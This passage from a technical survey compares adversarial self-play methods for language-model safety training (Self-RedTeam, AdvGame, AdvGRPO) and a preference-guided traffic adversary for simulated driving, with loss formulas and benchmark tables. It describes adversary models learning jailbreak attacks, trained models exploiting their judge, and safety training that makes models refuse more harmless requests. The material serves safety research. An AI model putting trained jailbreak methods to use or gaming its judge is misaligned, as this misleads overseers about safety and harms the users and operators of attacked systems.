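Suppose six of eight answers score 1 and two score 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each good answer has an advantage of 0.25/0.433 = 0.58 and each bad one −0.75/0.433 = −1.73. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, even if only one sentence made the answer unsafe.

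The loss for each token then uses PPO's clipped importance ratio. GRPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho \hat A,\; \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the network wrote it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good answer brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20 per cent, and a token in a bad answer brings none once its probability has fallen by 20 per cent. If a bad token has instead become 1.5 times as probable, the loss uses the full ratio and pushes it back down.

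Clipping has an effect only when training takes several gradient steps on one batch, because $\rho$ equals 1 at the first step. Self-RedTeam uses the same clipped loss, but its published pseudocode sums the gradients from all mini-batches before a single update, so the clip would have no effect. Both methods generate new exchanges for the next batch, and their ratios cover only the learner's own tokens, as in RARL. A penalty on the KL divergence from the original model discourages large changes in the text.

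AdvGame needs no ratio. Its main version uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a winning text $y_w$ and a losing text $y_l$. For the protagonist, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $x$ is the adversary's prompt, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta = 0.1$. At the start both logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the winner about 150 times as probable as under the original model and the loser 150 times less probable, the bracket is about 10 and the loss falls to 0.31.

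This formula does not use the probability that the generating network assigned to the texts, so a different version of the network can generate them. AdvGame samples from a moving average of each network's weights. As printed, the update gives the newest weights 95 per cent of the average, which would smooth very little. Paulus and colleagues call the 0.95 a decay rate, which usually means that the old average keeps 95 per cent. The second reading fits their results better, because the results were much worse without the average.

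### When one side wins every time

If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is 0 and the group contributes no gradient. This becomes common as one side wins more often. With scores of 0 and 1, a protagonist that is safe in 90 per cent of exchanges produces eight safe answers in 43 per cent of groups. If it is safe in 99 per cent of exchanges, that share rises to 92 per cent.

Fractional scores from the judge make exact ties rarer, but they also let a trivial difference between scores affect training as much as a large one. For example, six scores of 0.51 and two of 0.50 give the same advantages as six ones and two zeros.

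Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the protagonist dominates if neither side has trained beforehand, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. They therefore trained the adversary alone first. *MAGIC* (2026), which also uses two networks and GRPO, likewise trains the adversary on examples beforehand. Later users of RARL had adopted the opposite remedy, training the protagonist first.

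AdvGRPO also scores how well an attack prompt keeps to its goal and assigned strategy. The adversary can learn from this score even when every attack fails, though the well-formed prompts it then learns to write may still fail. AdvGRPO normalises the two scores separately before combining them so that neither dominates.

Self-RedTeam samples only one text per prompt and compares it with the average for that role in the batch. If all rewards are equal, tokens differ only in the penalty for departing from the original model. Normalisation enlarges these differences, so under the published formula the update would pull the network back towards the original model.

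AdvGame's judge has to choose a winner even when both answers are safe, so training continues. The choice may be close to arbitrary when the answers are almost equally good.

An adversary that wins often can also stop exploring. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that GRPO narrowed the adversary to a few kinds of attack, and two methods for keeping its token choices random did not fix this. Liu and colleagues saw the same narrowing when they trained an adversary against a fixed protagonist, with one tactic making up 86 per cent of attacks. When they trained both roles, no tactic exceeded 30 per cent.

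### Safety, refusals and general ability

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The first three columns show how often attacks from three fixed prompt sets succeeded, so lower is better. "Harmless" is the share of unusual but harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model answered. MMLU measures general knowledge, and Arena-Hard measures the quality of answers to difficult requests.

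| Method | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless | MMLU | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 100.0% | 71.8 | 55.5 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 98.4% | 71.9 | 52.2 |
| AdvGame, GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 93.6% | 71.9 | 51.5 |
| AdvGame, DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 71.8 | 61.3 |

AdvGame with DPO was the safest and kept its general ability, but it refused a few more harmless requests. Its runs could also use far more computing time, up to 16 graphics processors for 48 hours (768 processor-hours), while Self-RedTeam's runs used four processors for about two to four hours.

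The results were less balanced on Llama-3.1-8B. The GRPO version reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 58.6 to 1.5 per cent, but it answered only 45.6 per cent of the harmless requests, compared with 98.8 per cent for the original model and 69.9 per cent for the DPO version.

Ablations on Qwen suggest that AdvGame owes more to its judge and its averaged networks than to the adversary's learning:

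| Version of AdvGame with DPO | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Adversary learns only the format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one text at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaged networks | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

A learning adversary still helped, most clearly on WildJailbreak. The GRPO version used separate scores, as the third row did, and its results are closer to that row than to the full method. The judge may therefore explain much of GRPO's apparent weakness relative to DPO.

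Liu and colleagues tested the adversary's contribution on a 14-billion-parameter model. Training against fixed attacks reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 74.2 to 50.5 per cent, and self-play reduced it to 37.2 per cent. On DAN the two methods were nearly equal, at 10.4 and 10.6 per cent. Both methods also included training on ordinary conversation. Without it, self-play reduced attack success on WildJailbreak further, to 27.2 per cent, but the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from the original model's 36.9 per cent to 21.0 per cent.

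AdvGRPO used a different evaluation, so its results do not belong in the first table. The original Qwen model fails on 85.9 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks in AdvGRPO's evaluation and 69.6 per cent in the one used for the first table. Bullwinkel and colleagues nevertheless copied the figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame into their own tables.

| Adversary in AdvGRPO training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless | MMLU |
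|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 73.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 73.4 |
| 14 billion parameters | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 73.3 |

The larger adversary produced a safer protagonist, but the protagonist also refused more harmless requests, so part of the gain may be greater caution in general. Switching players at every step instead of every ten changed the WildJailbreak result only from 21.8 to 22.9 per cent, well within the variation between three seeds. Without the adversary's head start, the result was 32.1 per cent, but with a standard deviation of 16.9.

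Results on fixed prompts are weak evidence about the worst case. The closest equivalent to a retrained-adversary test uses search programs that adapt their prompts to the finished model. One of these programs, PAIR, succeeded in 45.0 per cent of cases against the original Qwen model, 37.2 per cent against Self-RedTeam and 7.2 per cent against AdvGame. Another, GCG, produces unreadable text, whereas AdvGame trains only on readable attacks. GCG succeeded slightly more often against AdvGame (25.3 per cent) than against Self-RedTeam (23.4 per cent).

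### ADV-0: preferences between traffic paths

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) applies preference learning to a simulated car. The protagonist drives, and the adversary generates paths for other traffic. Training on scenes from recorded journeys goes as follows:

1. A generator pretrained on real traffic proposes $K$ paths for a scene.
2. A simple program estimates the protagonist's return for each path by comparing it with the protagonist's recent drives in that scene.
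3. The program pairs paths that differ enough in shape and estimated return. The path with the lower return wins, and a DPO loss updates the generator.
4. With the generator frozen, the program draws new candidates, picks one at random with a preference for low returns, and trains the protagonist on the resulting traffic.
5. The process returns to step 1 with the updated protagonist.

The protagonist can use any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The adversary is trained to lower the protagonist's whole return, which includes progress and comfort, so it can find crashes as well as failures such as stalling at a junction.

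The ideal adversary follows the same rule as VALT's, with the probability of each path in ordinary traffic as the prior:

$$P^*(Y) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(Y)\, \exp(-J(Y)/\tau),$$

where $J(Y)$ is the protagonist's return when the other traffic follows path $Y$. Suppose another car has three options and $\tau = 0.1$:

| Path | Ordinary probability | Return | Ideal adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its lane | 70% | 0.6 | 40% |
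| Brakes | 25% | 0.5 | 39% |
| Cuts in | 5% | 0.4 | 21% |

Cutting in becomes four times as likely but does not dominate. In step 4, ADV-0 approximates this distribution by weighting each candidate by $\exp(-\hat J/\tau)$, where $\hat J$ is the estimated return. This weighting is correct if the candidates come from ordinary traffic. But if the generator has already learned the ideal distribution, the weighting counts the damage twice, as if the temperature were half as high, and cutting in would have a probability of 52 per cent.

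The limit on unrealistic traffic is also weaker than the formula suggests. DPO keeps the generator near the pretrained one only through the reference probabilities in its loss. Paulus and colleagues point out that the reward implied by DPO has no upper bound and can overwhelm the KL penalty. If one path wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the generator makes that path more likely relative to the others. In ADV-0's tests, however, the generated traffic scored about as well for realism as traffic from other methods.

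### What ADV-0's theorems and tests show

The convergence theorem assumes that each round finds the exact best adversary and an exact improvement of the driving policy. The updates are then a contraction and converge to a unique Nash equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. The theorem does not cover neural networks, a limited number of candidates or estimated returns.

A second theorem bounds the return in real traffic. It subtracts from the return against the adversary

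$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value and $D$ is the average KL divergence between the trained and pretrained generators. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $D = 0.01$, this is 14 times $V_{\max}$, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. It becomes informative only if $D$ is below about 0.00005.

The experiments used scenes from real driving logs in the MetaDrive simulator. The table averages the results of six reinforcement-learning algorithms, each run with five seeds, over ordinary traffic and four kinds of adversarial traffic. CAT is an earlier driving method that looks for likely collisions. It is unrelated to the curriculum method of the same name.

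| Training traffic | Route completed | Crash rate | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 64.4% | 32.0% | 38.7 |
| Hand-written attacks | 65.0% | 28.7% | 40.1 |
| CAT | 67.6% | 27.9% | 42.3 |
| ADV-0, generator not trained | 68.3% | 25.8% | 42.7 |
| ADV-0 | 71.0% | 24.0% | 46.1 |

Without a trained generator, ADV-0 had almost the same return as CAT, so most of the full method's gain in return over CAT comes from preference learning. In ordinary traffic, policies trained with ADV-0 crashed in 15.9 per cent of cases, compared with 20.9 per cent for policies trained on recorded traffic. In rare, dangerous scenes from real logs, where other cars could react, ADV-0 policies had near misses in 63 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent for CAT.

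Training against ADV-0 produced better drivers than training against the hand-written attacks, even though the hand-written attacks were stronger. They made an ordinary trained driver crash in 69.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 40.7 per cent for ADV-0. Results also got worse when ADV-0 always picked the most harmful candidate, perhaps because the protagonist then met attacks it could not yet handle.

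### Sampling compared with a critic

Sampling removes the need for a critic network but requires generating and judging more text. For each seed, AdvGame generates two attack prompts and four answers and calls the judge up to five times. For a group of eight single-turn attacks, AdvGRPO generates 16 texts and scores each one. Self-RedTeam needs only two texts, but its batch average mixes easy and hard prompts, which makes the advantages noisier. A critic, by contrast, can evaluate a new action without running the simulator, as M2TD3 does when it compares candidate parameters.

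The scores are for texts that the players have just produced, so they avoid the errors that stale data and extrapolation cause in critics. But they give no information about attacks that the adversary didn't sample. If it writes a certain kind of attack once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight will include one less than 1 per cent of the time. A continuous adversary could move towards such an attack in small steps by following a critic's slope, if the slope were right.

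A judge's errors are harder to remove than a critic's, because new rewards can correct a critic's estimates but nothing in these training loops corrects the judge. When AdvGame's judge scored texts one at a time, training rewards improved while benchmark results became much worse. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to the players exploiting the judge. Liu and colleagues checked for the same problem by training with a different judge, Qwen3Guard. The resulting model also did well when WildGuard evaluated it, so its gains were not specific to the judge used in training.

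ADV-0 needs little computation to estimate returns because it only compares the shapes of paths. In a test with 12,800 simulated drives, it ranked 80 per cent of pairs correctly. The attacks it chose left the protagonist with a return of 29.9, compared with 27.6 for the attacks that full simulation would have chosen. Some errors are probably systematic, since the protagonist's recorded path does not change in response to a new attack. If the protagonist would have braked for a car that cuts in, the comparison may still count a collision, and the generator then learns an attack that the protagonist can already avoid. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* suggests using the protagonist's own critic to estimate returns in more complex traffic. This could account for the protagonist's reactions, but the critic's errors on unfamiliar paths would then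 determine which attacks the adversary learns.
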